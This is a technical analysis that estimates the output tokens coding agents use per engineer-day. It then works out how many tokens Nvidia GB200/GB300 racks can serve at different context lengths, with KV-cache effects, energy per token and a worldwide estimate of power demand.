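### A value for the estimate

The first column of numbers in the table uses Epoch AI's mix of 25 input tokens to one output token, and the second uses the mix in the engineer's records. Dollar amounts are converted to tokens at Opus prices.

| Daily use | Output tokens, Epoch AI's mix | Output tokens, recorded mix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average Claude Code developer, $13 | 220,000 | 60,000 |
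| Engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues | – | 70,000 |
| Average Meta employee | 0.9 million | 86,000 |
| Reported Apple ceiling, $300 | 5 million | 1.4 million |
| Median OpenAI researcher, $600 | 10 million | 2.7 million |
| OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile, $7,000 | 117 million | 32 million |

On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens for every eight hours the work would take a human. Steinberger's agents wrote roughly 100 to 250 million tokens a day, and The Next Web compares their work to that of a mid-sized engineering team. If that means 30 engineers, a day of one engineer's work took roughly 3 to 8 million tokens. However, nobody measured how much the agents accomplished.

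The low figures in the table come from people who do most of their work themselves. Suppose the average Claude Code developer gets the 30% increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found. The 60,000 to 220,000 tokens then add about a third of an engineer-day of work, so a full engineer-day takes about 200,000 to 700,000. Together, the data on ordinary users, OpenAI's researchers and METR's tasks suggest a range of about 300,000 to 15 million output tokens per engineer-day. Three million is a reasonable central value, close to the OpenAI median and to the middle of the range from METR's tasks. The 10 million in the 100-engineer example is on the high side.

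The central value of 3 million tokens applies only to work with long contexts. The average request in the engineer's records contained about 266,000 tokens, and would have contained roughly 75,000 if every task had begun in a fresh session. Steinberger's requests averaged 79,000. Many benchmarks measure chip speed with 8,000 tokens of input, and using such a speed here would greatly understate the computing needed to produce the 3 million tokens.

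## How many tokens a rack of AI chips can serve to coding agents

An engineer-day of agent work takes about 3 million output tokens. The next input to the formula is the number of tokens a chip can produce per second. Large models run on many chips at once, and Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems connect 72 chips in one rack so they can work as a single machine. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how fast these racks could serve Kimi K2.6, then corrected the result with benchmark data.

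A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second on 4-bit numbers. It can move 576 terabytes per second in and out of its 13.4 terabytes of HBM. Kimi K2.6 has about 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but each token passes through only 32 billion of them (the active weights).

### Two limits on speed

To run a model, the chips have to do arithmetic and move data between memory and their arithmetic units. They can do both at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

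**time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)**

In prefill, the number of operations per input token is

**2 × active weights + 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers**

The first term is one multiplication and one addition for each active weight. The second is for attention, which relates each token to the tokens before it. For each earlier token, attention uses two lists of numbers, a key of length d_k and a value of length d_v. Each layer repeats this in many parallel units called heads.

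For a request with 8,000 input tokens, the active weights require 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or 512 trillion, operations, which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. The rack reads the weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, and writes each request's KV cache in 0.0005 milliseconds. For 100 requests, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the data movement about 1, so arithmetic limits prefill.

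In decode, the rack has to read the weights and every request's cache again for each new token, but it does the arithmetic for only one token per request. If B requests are running and each reply has 1,000 tokens, decode takes

- **data movement: 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**
- **arithmetic: 0.5 × B milliseconds**

During decode, moving data always takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits speed. Kimi K2.6 would need more bandwidth if it did not compress its KV cache. The compression roughly triples the attention arithmetic in decode, but the chips have spare arithmetic capacity.

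### Serving many requests at once

Serving software can use this spare capacity. While the rack is writing replies to one batch of requests, it can process the input of the next batch in pieces, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a whole batch is then the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total data-movement time, over both stages:

**time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**

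The two are equal at about 870 simultaneous requests. Below that number, adding requests adds little time, because the chips read the weights once for the whole batch. Above it, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so more requests only make each user wait longer. The table applies the formula to four batch sizes.

| Simultaneous requests | Time per batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
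|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

A rack that serves one user therefore produces less than a five-hundredth of its maximum output. The exact crossover depends on the time taken by decode arithmetic, which Epoch AI gives inconsistently. One step of its derivation uses 0.3 × B milliseconds instead of 0.5 × B, which would move the crossover to about 1,090 requests and raise the maximum output by 15%.

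Real systems show the same trade-off at much lower speeds. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest rack, from the benchmarking group MLCommons. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total and 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced about 48,900 in total but only 32 for each user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. That would be slow for a person at a keyboard but could be acceptable for an agent working overnight. However, slower agents take longer on each task, so more of them must run at once to do the same work.

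Speculative decoding also speeds up decode. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass, so the weights and caches are read one less time. According to Epoch AI, this triples decode speed for a given number of requests, but total output rises only by a factor of 1.6 to 2 because prefill is no faster. Speculative decoding doesn't help once arithmetic is the limit, since the main model still has to do the arithmetic for every predicted token.

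### Correcting the theory with benchmark runs

With both techniques, the theoretical output of a GB200 rack is a little over 600,000 tokens per second at 8,000 tokens of input. Real racks are slower because chips seldom reach their rated speeds and lose time communicating with one another. Epoch AI measured the shortfall using InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture as K2.6, and looked for the values of three unknowns that best matched the measured speeds:

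- **Compute efficiency, 65%:** the chips do arithmetic at about two thirds of their rated speed.
- **Bandwidth efficiency, 30%:** they move data at less than a third of the rated speed. This low value also absorbs the time spent on sending data between chips.
- **Fixed delay, 5 milliseconds per token:** scheduling and communication take this long regardless of how many requests the rack is serving.

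These corrections reduce the output of a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens per second.

The corrected figure is still an extrapolation. On average, the uncorrected theory predicted speeds five times as high as those measured in the benchmark runs. The gap was smaller in the fastest runs, but those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. The benchmark's standard requests at the time had at most 8,000 input tokens, so the runs provide little evidence about coding agents, which use much longer contexts.

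### All the racks sold by the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, or roughly 3.5 million chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how many tokens these racks could produce in total, with averages per rack and per chip. The estimates assume 1,000 output tokens per request.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Per rack | Per chip |
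|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 5,800 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 1,700 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 10,400 | 145 |

Output falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, although the input is only 16 times longer. The arithmetic for the weights grows in proportion to the input, so it increases 16-fold. Attention relates each token to all those before it, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the input length and increases 256-fold, and the total rises by an amount in between. Longer inputs also lower the number of requests at which arithmetic becomes the limit, from 869 at 8,000 tokens to 130 at 25,000.

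Epoch AI chose 8,000 tokens largely because many benchmarks use it, and 25,000 because that was the average for agents' coding requests in two datasets. The bottom row fits more recent recordings better. The median request in Quilici and colleagues' full set of coding sessions has 142,000 input tokens, and the engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study averaged even more per request.

These racks made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured by arithmetic speed. Multiplying their output by 2.5 would not give a reliable world total, because the other 60% includes older chips that are far worse at serving agents and chips from other companies, some of which do well. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Amazon's Trainium3 beat every other chip tested except Vera Rubin in agent performance per dollar.

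### When most of the input is already cached

Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the rack has never processed any of the text in a request before. With a coding agent, the rack has already processed some of that text at nearly every turn. The 128,000-token row therefore includes a lot of computation that a rack with a working cache would skip.

AgentX, the agent test that SemiAnalysis added to InferenceX in August 2026, comes much closer to real use. It replays 393 Claude Code sessions that the firm's staff recorded. About 44% of them include subagents, and the median pause between turns, mostly time for tools to run, is 3.8 seconds. The test replaces the private text with synthetic text but keeps the lengths, pauses and pattern of repetition, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. Each replayed session starts with a unique marker, so a system cannot gain speed by reusing the cache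 from an earlier replay.

In these sessions, more than 95% of the input can come from the cache. Epoch AI's formulas give a rough idea of how much that helps. In the single-exchange version, 1,000 output tokens come with 128,000 tokens of fresh input, compared with about 13,500 in Vartziotis and colleagues' records, roughly a tenth as many. The model still has to relate each fresh token to the whole context, so the arithmetic falls by somewhat less, from about 96 milliseconds of rack time to around 20.

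The cache does not reduce the amount of memory read during decode. A cache of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 gigabytes, and at 30% bandwidth efficiency, reading it 1,000 times takes 26 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth then becomes the limit, and a rack would produce about 38,000 output tokens per second, or 530 per chip. This is nearly four times Epoch AI's figure. Speculative decoding could raise throughput slightly before arithmetic became the limit again.

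#### Where the cache is kept

That gain depends on keeping the cache of every running session, including those waiting for a tool to finish. If the rack deletes a session's cache to make room for another, it must process that session's whole text again, so the amount of HBM can matter more than its speed.

Quilici and colleagues compared two servers, one with eight Nvidia B200 chips and one with eight B300s, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The B300 server had 50% more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but could hold about twice as much cache, 43 million tokens against 22 million, because the model's weights take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions, the B300 server read 91% of its input from cache in HBM. The B200 server, with only 196 sessions, read 73% from HBM and nearly another 20% from ordinary computer memory, which is slower but much cheaper.

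Fetching a cache from ordinary memory is usually worthwhile for long contexts. In one test that Quilici and colleagues cite, loading 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while processing them again took about 2.5 seconds. Nexithon Technologies reports on a trial in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one eight-chip B300 server for eight hours. When the server kept caches only in HBM, 60% of its prefill work was on text it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage raised output 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so it has an interest in the result. The gain would probably be smaller on a less crowded system, because 512 sessions is a heavy load for one server.

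Software also often fails to use the cache it has. In one of Quilici and colleagues' tests, a system took only 29% of its input from the cache, when it could in principle have taken 96%. Each group of chips held its own part of the cache, and a session that was sent to the wrong group had to start again. In another test, a change to AMD's serving software raised the share of input taken from the cache from 6% to 96% on the same hardware.

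#### What the benchmark measures

Measured output speeds are well below the 530 tokens per second that the theory predicts. SemiAnalysis reports AgentX results of 5,600 to 17,200 tokens per second per chip for GLM 5.3, an open model with 744 billion weights, on GB300 racks. The figure depends on how fast the rack serves each user. These counts must include input tokens, because at the top speed a million tokens cost 3.7 cents, less than a hundredth of what Moonshot charges for a million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If they also include cached tokens, and one token in 214 to 320 is output, as in the AgentX sessions, each chip generates at most 54 to 80 output tokens per second.

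Several things could explain the difference. GLM 5.3 is a different model, and the tests may have served each user much faster than the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI assumes, which would reduce total output. The software is also immature. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, changing how one serving program alternates between prefill and decode raised output by 141%, though users waited longer for the first token.

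Caching should therefore raise Epoch AI's estimate for long contexts, perhaps fourfold, but the systems tested so far appear to fall short of even the original estimate. A reasonable working value for a model like Kimi K2.6 is 145 output tokens per second per chip, which lies between the raised estimate and the test results. This value could be three or four times too high or too low.

### Why arithmetic speed is a poor measure

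H100-equivalents normally compare chips by FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. By this measure, a GB300 chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s at 8-bit precision. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index is the modeled number of tokens each chip could serve on a fixed set of workloads, expressed in GB300-equivalents. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 chip is equivalent to about 25 H100s on agent workloads, ten times its advantage in FLOP/s.

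Memory explains much of the gap. The next table shows how many sessions of 128,000 tokens would fit in HBM alongside Kimi K2.6. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and each session's cache takes up 4.5 gigabytes.

| System | HBM | Left after the weights | Sessions | Sessions per chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 H100 chips | 0.64 TB | 0.14 TB | 31 | 4 |
| 8 B300 chips | 2.3 TB | 1.8 TB | 400 | 50 |
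| 72 GB200 chips | 13.4 TB | 12.9 TB | 2,900 | 40 |
| 72 GB300 chips | 20.7 TB | 20.2 TB | 4,500 | 63 |

The weights fill more than three quarters of the H100s' memory, leaving room for so few sessions that the chips spend most of their time reading weights for a small batch. Each GB300 chip has room for about 16 times as many sessions. Tests on real hardware show a similarly wide gap. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 20-fold lead for the GB300 over Hopper, the H100's chip generation, in a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can serve at once.

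Communication between chips also matters. In the index, a GB300 chip in a 72-chip rack scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 chip in an eight-chip server, although the silicon is the same. The difference between 63 and 50 sessions in the table explains only part of that gap. The rack also benefits because many more requests share each read of the weights, and fast links let all 72 chips exchange results without long waits.

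The index is modelled rather than measured, so it may share some of the weaknesses of Epoch AI's May calculation. But with a gap this wide, counting the racks of each type and multiplying each count by that type's measured or modelled speed is safer than multiplying a total in H100-equivalents by the speed of a real H100.

### Models of unknown size

All these figures are for open models, whose developers publish the number of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose this number for their models, which are more capable. Kimi K2.6 scores 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

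Epoch AI concludes from prices that GPT-5.5 is a significantly larger model than Kimi K2.6. An output token from GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price as gross profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve. Quilici and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 have about as many weights as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion, but they do not say what they base this on.

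The number of weights does not translate directly into speed, because different parts of a model use different resources:

- **Active weights** determine most of the arithmetic for short requests. If Kimi K2.6 had three times as many, with the same attention, a rack would produce about half as many tokens at 8,000 tokens of input. At long contexts with a working cache, the effect would be smaller, because reading the cache takes much of the time.
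- **All the weights together** take up memory. At 4 bits each, the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 fill 1.4 terabytes, only 7% of a GB300 rack. They would not fit on eight H100s at all. The advantage of new chips therefore grows with the model. NVIDIA reports that GB300 racks deliver up to 15 times as much agent output per megawatt as H200s (H100s with more memory) on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3.
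- **The size of the cache per token** determines how many long sessions fit in memory and how fast the rack can write. It depends on the design of the attention layers more than on the number of weights. In Qwen3.5, for example, some layers store a fixed amount of data however long the context grows.

Outsiders don't know any of these three numbers for the leading closed models, and the price comparison, though crude, doesn't require them. If a frontier model costs four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6, the working value of 145 output tokens per second per chip falls to about 36, and the same work needs four times as many chips unless the frontier model uses fewer tokens to finish it.

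## How much electricity coding agents use

The number of chips is not enough to give the electricity, because two chips that draw the same power can differ many times over in how fast they write. The energy of a token is the power drawn divided by the speed:

**watt-hours per 1,000 output tokens = watts per chip ÷ (3.6 × output tokens per second per chip)**

Researchers can estimate how much electricity coding agents use by measuring the power and speed of a working system, or by starting from published figures for energy use per token. The results of the two methods currently differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because the methods treat long contexts differently.

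### Agents per megawatt

In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark of how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt its chips draw. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes how the benchmark replays sessions in which agents fixed problems in public code projects, over as many as 200 turns. The software doubles the number of agents until the system misses a speed target, then narrows the range to find the highest number that passes. At the lowest target, three quarters of requests must run at 20 tokens per second or faster, and 95% must return their first token within ten seconds. The higher targets are 60 and 180 tokens per second.

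*AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) lists the launch results for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the lowest target. Dividing agents per chip by agents per megawatt gives the power each chip drew.

| System | Agents per megawatt | Agents per chip | Power per chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GB300, 72-chip rack | 61,354 | 57.5 | 940 W |
| B300, single server | 21,053 | – | – |
| AMD MI355X | 3,551 | – | – |
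| H200 | 2,594 | 1.4 | 540 W |

The threefold gap between the B300 and the GB300 comes mainly from linking 72 chips in one rack. The gap between the GB300 and the two systems at the bottom probably overstates the difference in hardware, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 and B300 systems for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the other two without the makers' help.

NVIDIA gives the top figure for a speed of 30 tokens per second, while Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the same rack at 20 tokens per second. Both could be right, since a rack can serve more agents if each one runs more slowly.

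At 61,354 agents per megawatt, each agent uses about 16 watts. An agent that wrote 30 tokens per second without pausing would take 28 hours to produce 3 million tokens, the central value for an engineer-day, and would use 0.45 kilowatt-hours. Actual use is higher because agents stop to wait for tools. This estimate also applies to short contexts, since requests in AA-AgentPerf average about 27,000 input tokens, a fifth of the median in SemiAnalysis' recordings of Claude Code.

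Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now defines it as total tokens per second per megawatt, plotted against the speed each agent gets. That total includes cached input, so it does not fit the formula above.

### A larger model at a higher speed

NVIDIA (2026) reports results from a more demanding test, MLPerf Endpoints, for agents running on Kimi K3 at just over 50 tokens per second each. The median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. The last two rows below are calculated from the other rows.

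| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Concurrent agents | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Agents per megawatt | 800 | 10,150 |
| Watt-hours per 1,000 tokens | 7.5 | 0.7 |

The totals appear to count only output tokens, since they are slightly below the number of agents multiplied by the speed of each.

The GB300 served 61,354 agents per megawatt in one benchmark and 800 in the other. The benchmark with the lower result used a larger model (Kimi K3 instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro) and longer contexts, and it counted the power the operator provisions for the system instead of only what the chips draw. Its required speed probably mattered most. To give each agent 50 tokens per second, the system could serve only one agent per chip, so each read of the model's weights produced few tokens.

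A Vera Rubin chip generated 28 times as many tokens per second as a GB300 chip but had two and a half times the electrical power, so the gain per kilowatt was 11-fold. Nvidia chose a speed at which the GB300 performs poorly. At an even higher speed, 160 tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia measured a gain of up to 30-fold. The gain is probably smaller for agents that work overnight at 20 tokens per second.

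### From the chip to the data centre

AA-AgentPerf counts only the power used by the chips and their HBM, not the rest of the server or the building. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) puts AI chips at 50% to 70% of the power provisioned in a data centre. At that share, a GB300 chip that draws 940 watts requires 1,300 to 1,900 watts in total, and a rack of 72 requires 96 to 135 kilowatts. Quilici and colleagues run the AgentX tests on just over 1,000 chips of many types using about 2 megawatts, or slightly less than 2,000 watts per chip.

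Engineers measure a data center's power overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total power divided by IT power. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as converting electricity into tokens, gives an industry average of about 1.56 and 1.08 to 1.09 for the best sites. The same racks therefore need over 40% more electricity at an average site than at one of the best.

Reasonable working values for a GB300 chip are 1,700 watts of IT power and a PUE of 1.2, which give a total of about 2,000 watts. That is twice the 1,000 watts per chip used for the firm of 100 engineers. If each chip produces 145 output tokens per second, the working speed for a model like Kimi K2.6 at long contexts, 1,000 tokens take 3.8 watt-hours and an engineer-day takes about 11.5 kilowatt-hours, or about 40% of what an average American household uses in a day. If a frontier model needs four times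 as much chip time per token, an engineer-day takes 46 kilowatt-hours.

### The energy of a cached token

Most published figures for energy per token come from short requests. For a model with about 65 billion weights on H100 chips, *Position* gives about 3.5 joules per output token, or 1 watt-hour per 1,000 tokens. Storing the weights at 4 bits reduces this to about 1.2 joules, and a test with a compressed KV cache and a larger batch reached 1.1 joules. At 1 watt-hour per 1,000 tokens, generating the output tokens for an engineer-day of work takes 3 kilowatt-hours. But an agent reads hundreds of cached tokens for each one it writes, so a small error in the energy per cached token can affect the total more than everything else in the estimate.

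In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents turned a written task into a preliminary design for an ammonia plant, including simulations, piping diagrams, a layout and a safety study. The design sessions cost $224. They used 565 million cached tokens and 3.16 million output tokens, the latter close to the central value for an engineer-day. The sessions used an estimated 6 to 116 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

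Generating the output takes only 3.2 kilowatt-hours at 1 watt-hour per 1,000 tokens. Cached tokens add 2.8 kilowatt-hours at 0.005 watt-hours per 1,000, which gives the low end of the range, or 113 kilowatt-hours at 0.2 watt-hours per 1,000, which gives the high end. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which rate is closer for the models these companies sell.

Vartziotis and colleagues tried to calculate it for their engineer's ten weeks of Claude Code sessions. Their model charges a cached token only for the memory read that each new output token requires. The total depends on how the calculation treats the cache:

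- **Output only: 9.9 kilowatt-hours.** This comes from EcoLogits, an existing tool that ignores input tokens altogether.
- **Cached tokens free: 37 kilowatt-hours.** The model counts fresh input and output.
- **Cached tokens read from memory: 248 kilowatt-hours,** with a range of 105 to 585 that reflects the unknown size of Anthropic's models.
- **Cached tokens processed afresh: 456 kilowatt-hours.** This is what the same sessions would take without a cache.

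The third estimate best describes what the chips do. It comes to about 5 kilowatt-hours per working day for an engineer who still did much of the work. Reading the cache accounts for about 90% of the IT energy. If every task had begun in a fresh session, the estimate would be at most about 60% lower.

The difference between 37 and 248 kilowatt-hours corresponds to 0.22 watt-hours per 1,000 cached tokens, slightly above the high end for the ammonia plant. But a fixed rate per cached token is misleading, because with the same context, a 1,000-token reply takes ten times as much cache reading as a 100-token one.

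#### Is the high estimate plausible?

The most important part of the calculation is also the least tested. Vartziotis and colleagues checked their model against requests with 500 tokens of input, but the engineer's requests were hundreds of times longer. An experiment on three open models supported the form of the calculation, since the time per output token grew almost linearly with context length, but it did not show how many joules each read takes. When the researchers used the energy an H100 needs to stream data from memory, 26 trillionths of a joule per bit, their low estimate fell from 105 to 33 kilowatt-hours. They place their figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range.

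The size of the cache matters even more. At the H100's rate, reading Kimi K2.6's 4.5-gigabyte cache for a 128,000-token context once takes 0.9 joules. Vartziotis and colleagues' low estimate for their typical request, whose context is about a fifth longer, is 34 joules per output token, because they assume both a larger cache per token and more energy per bit. With Kimi's compact cache and the engineer's average reply length, the energy would fall to about 0.002 watt-hours per 1,000 cached tokens, a hundredth of their central figure. If Anthropic compresses its cache as well as Moonshot does, cached tokens add little to electricity use.

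Chip speeds give another reason to doubt the high figure. The engineer's sessions contained 3.6 million output tokens, so 248 kilowatt-hours is 69 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens. A chip with 2,000 watts of total power would use that much if it generated only 8 tokens per second. The GB300 system in MLPerf Endpoints generated 46 tokens per second per chip, even with a very large model and just one agent for each chip. Speeds as low as 8 are more believable on Hopper chips, and other researchers measured the energy model's coefficients on a Hopper chip.

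The next table converts all the figures to an engineer-day of 3 million output tokens. They do not all count the same equipment.

| Basis | Watt-hours per 1,000 output tokens | Kilowatt-hours per engineer-day |
|---|---:|---:|
| AA-AgentPerf, GB300, chips only | at least 0.15 | at least 0.45 |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Vera Rubin | 0.7 | 2 |
| 65-billion-weight model, short requests | 1 | 3 |
| Working values for the GB300 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
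| MLPerf Endpoints, GB300 | 7.5 | 23 |
| Ammonia plant | 1.9–37 | 6–110 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, cache read from memory | 69 (29–162) | 206 (87–485) |

For current racks and long contexts, 11.5 kilowatt-hours is a sensible central value, and anything from 2 to 50 would be unsurprising. The figure would exceed 100 only if the chips were much slower than those in the benchmarks, or if closed models cost far more to run than their prices suggest.

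### Computing for tools and tests

Agents compile programs and run tests on ordinary processors (CPUs), often on separate machines. The estimates above leave this work out. AA-AgentPerf replaces each tool call with a pause of up to five seconds, typically about one second, and Vartziotis and colleagues exclude the tools that ran on the engineer's side.

The sessions recorded in AgentX allow a rough guess at how much electricity the tools use. At 35 tokens per second, a median reply of 413 tokens takes about 12 seconds to generate, and the median pause before the next turn is 3.8 seconds. Tools therefore run for about a third as long as the model spends generating text. At that speed, 3 million tokens take 24 hours to generate, which implies nearly 8 hours of tool use per engineer-day. If a tool call keeps 100 watts of processor and memory busy, the tools add about 0.8 kilowatt-hours, or 7%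 of the central value. If every call occupied a whole server at 1,000 watts, the tools would add two thirds of the central value.

Both wattages are assumptions, and most projects are probably closer to the first. Searching a file or printing its contents takes almost no computing. But medians don't reflect the rare calls that account for most of the computing on a large project, such as a test suite that occupies many machines for an hour. Agents may also run such tests more often than people do, because they test after every change, even when the tests are slow.

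In Quilici and colleagues' tests, each eight-chip server also set aside 3 terabytes of ordinary memory for KV caches. They find that servers work best with 1.5 to 3 times as much ordinary memory as HBM for caches, since systems typically keep a copy of everything in HBM. AA-AgentPerf does not include the power this ordinary memory draws, but the allowance for the rest of the data centre should cover it.

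Chip makers have begun to design CPUs for agents' tool calls. In Nvidia's comparison for a 100-megawatt data centre, its Vera CPU supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest conventional server processor (Coutand, 2026, *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*). If this holds in ordinary use, it would cut the electricity for tools by more than a third. Nvidia sells the processor, yet it argues for buying one because data centres are short of power and does not mention a shortage of CPUs.

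## A worked estimate for the whole world

This estimate applies the formula to the whole world. The inputs come from published figures, but the combination is original and nobody else has checked it.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Engineer-days per working day | 30 million |
| Output tokens per engineer-day | 0.8, 8 or 25 million; central value 3 million |
| Model | Kimi K2.6 |
| Hardware | 27,000 GB200 and 21,000 GB300 racks (3.46 million chips) |
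| Output of all the racks, 25,000 input tokens per request | 6 billion tokens per second |
| Output of all the racks, 128,000 input tokens per request | 0.5 billion tokens per second |
| Share of time in use | 100% |

The 0.8 and 8 million token levels are the ends of the range for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, and the 25 million level is Apple's reported $300 limit converted at the price of a cheap model. An agent writing nonstop at 35 tokens per second produces about 1 million tokens in eight hours, so the three levels are equivalent to about 0.8, 8 and 25 agents writing all day in place of each engineer. The central value is equivalent to three agents, close to the 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday that OpenAI measured in its research organisation.

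### From engineer-days to gigawatts

At the central value, 30 million engineer-days take 90 trillion output tokens a day, or 1.04 billion per second. If requests have 128,000 input tokens, all 48,000 racks together produce 0.5 billion per second. The work therefore needs 2.1 times as many racks, or about 100,000, containing 7.2 million chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 1,833 watts per GB200 chip and 1,944 watts per GB300 chip, or 132 and 140 kilowatts per rack. The servers in all 48,000 racks can therefore draw 6.5 gigawatts. Other IT equipment adds about 14% (range 0% to 35%), bringing total IT power to 7.4 gigawatts.

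That is about 2,140 watts per chip, compared with the 1,700 watts used earlier to calculate the energy of an engineer-day. The higher figure is the peak draw, which the operator's grid connection must be able to supply. The lower figure estimates the draw while the equipment is serving agents, so it is better for calculating the electricity bill.

| Output tokens per engineer-day | Output tokens per day | Tokens per second | Share of the racks, 25,000-token requests | Share of the racks, 128,000-token requests | IT power, 25,000 / 128,000 |
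|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 million | 24 trillion | 0.28 billion | 5% | 56% | 0.3 / 4.1 GW |
| 3 million (central) | 90 trillion | 1.04 billion | 17% | 208% | 1.3 / 15 GW |
| 8 million | 240 trillion | 2.8 billion | 46% | 556% | 3.4 / 41 GW |
| 25 million | 750 trillion | 8.7 billion | 145% | 1,740% | 11 / 129 GW |

The estimates range from 0.3 to 129 gigawatts. For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all the AI chips in Epoch AI's count needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. The central case with long requests would need more power than that, and the most demanding case would need more than ten times as much.

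The percentages are shares of the racks sold by the end of 2025, on the assumption that every rack runs software agents and none trains models or serves other users. Capacity has grown since then, but the 2025 fleet is still a useful unit of measurement because its composition and speed are known.

### Which context length to use

The two columns of the table differ 12-fold, so choosing between them matters more than most of the other decisions. Recorded sessions favour the column with longer requests. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a median of 88,000 input tokens per request in its replayed coding sessions, with one request in ten over 272,000 and one in a hundred over 675,000.

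A world total depends on the average, which a few very long requests pull well above the median. Quilici and colleagues describe the lengths in their sessions as roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve. For such a distribution,

**average = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(90th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.28**

A median of 88,000 input tokens and a 90th percentile of 272,000 give a σ of 0.88 and an average of about 130,000 input tokens per request. The curve fits well, since it predicts a 99th percentile of 681,000, almost the same as the recorded one. The same method gives an average reply of about 970 tokens, based on a median of 413 and a 90th percentile of 2,200. Epoch AI's longest setting, 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, is therefore very close to the average request in these sessions, though Epoch AI chose it on little more than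 anecdotes.

Using averages instead of medians also brings the fastest AgentX result for GLM 5.3 on GB300 racks closer to the 145 output tokens per second per chip assumed here. The result was at most 80 with medians, but rises to 127 with averages, where one token in 135 is output.

But people produced these sessions, and agents working alone might send shorter requests, averaging about 77,000 tokens, judging by Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate for fresh sessions and the requests from Peter Steinberger's agents. At that length, interpolating between the two columns on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.1 billion tokens per second for all the racks sold by the end of 2025. The central case needs nearly all of them, or about 7 gigawatts. The central estimate is 7 to 15 gigawatts, depending on how short the agents keep their context.

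### Checking with energy per token

Measurements of energy use provide a second way to estimate the power needed. At 1.04 billion output tokens per second, each watt-hour used per 1,000 tokens adds 3.75 gigawatts to the world's average load on a working day.

| Basis | Watt-hours per 1,000 output tokens | World total |
|---|---:|---:|
| MLPerf Endpoints, Vera Rubin | 0.7 | 2.6 GW |
| 65-billion-weight model, short requests | 1 | 3.8 GW |
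| Working values for the GB300 | 3.8 | 14 GW |
| MLPerf Endpoints, GB300 | 7.5 | 28 GW |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | 69 (29–162) | 260 GW (110–610) |

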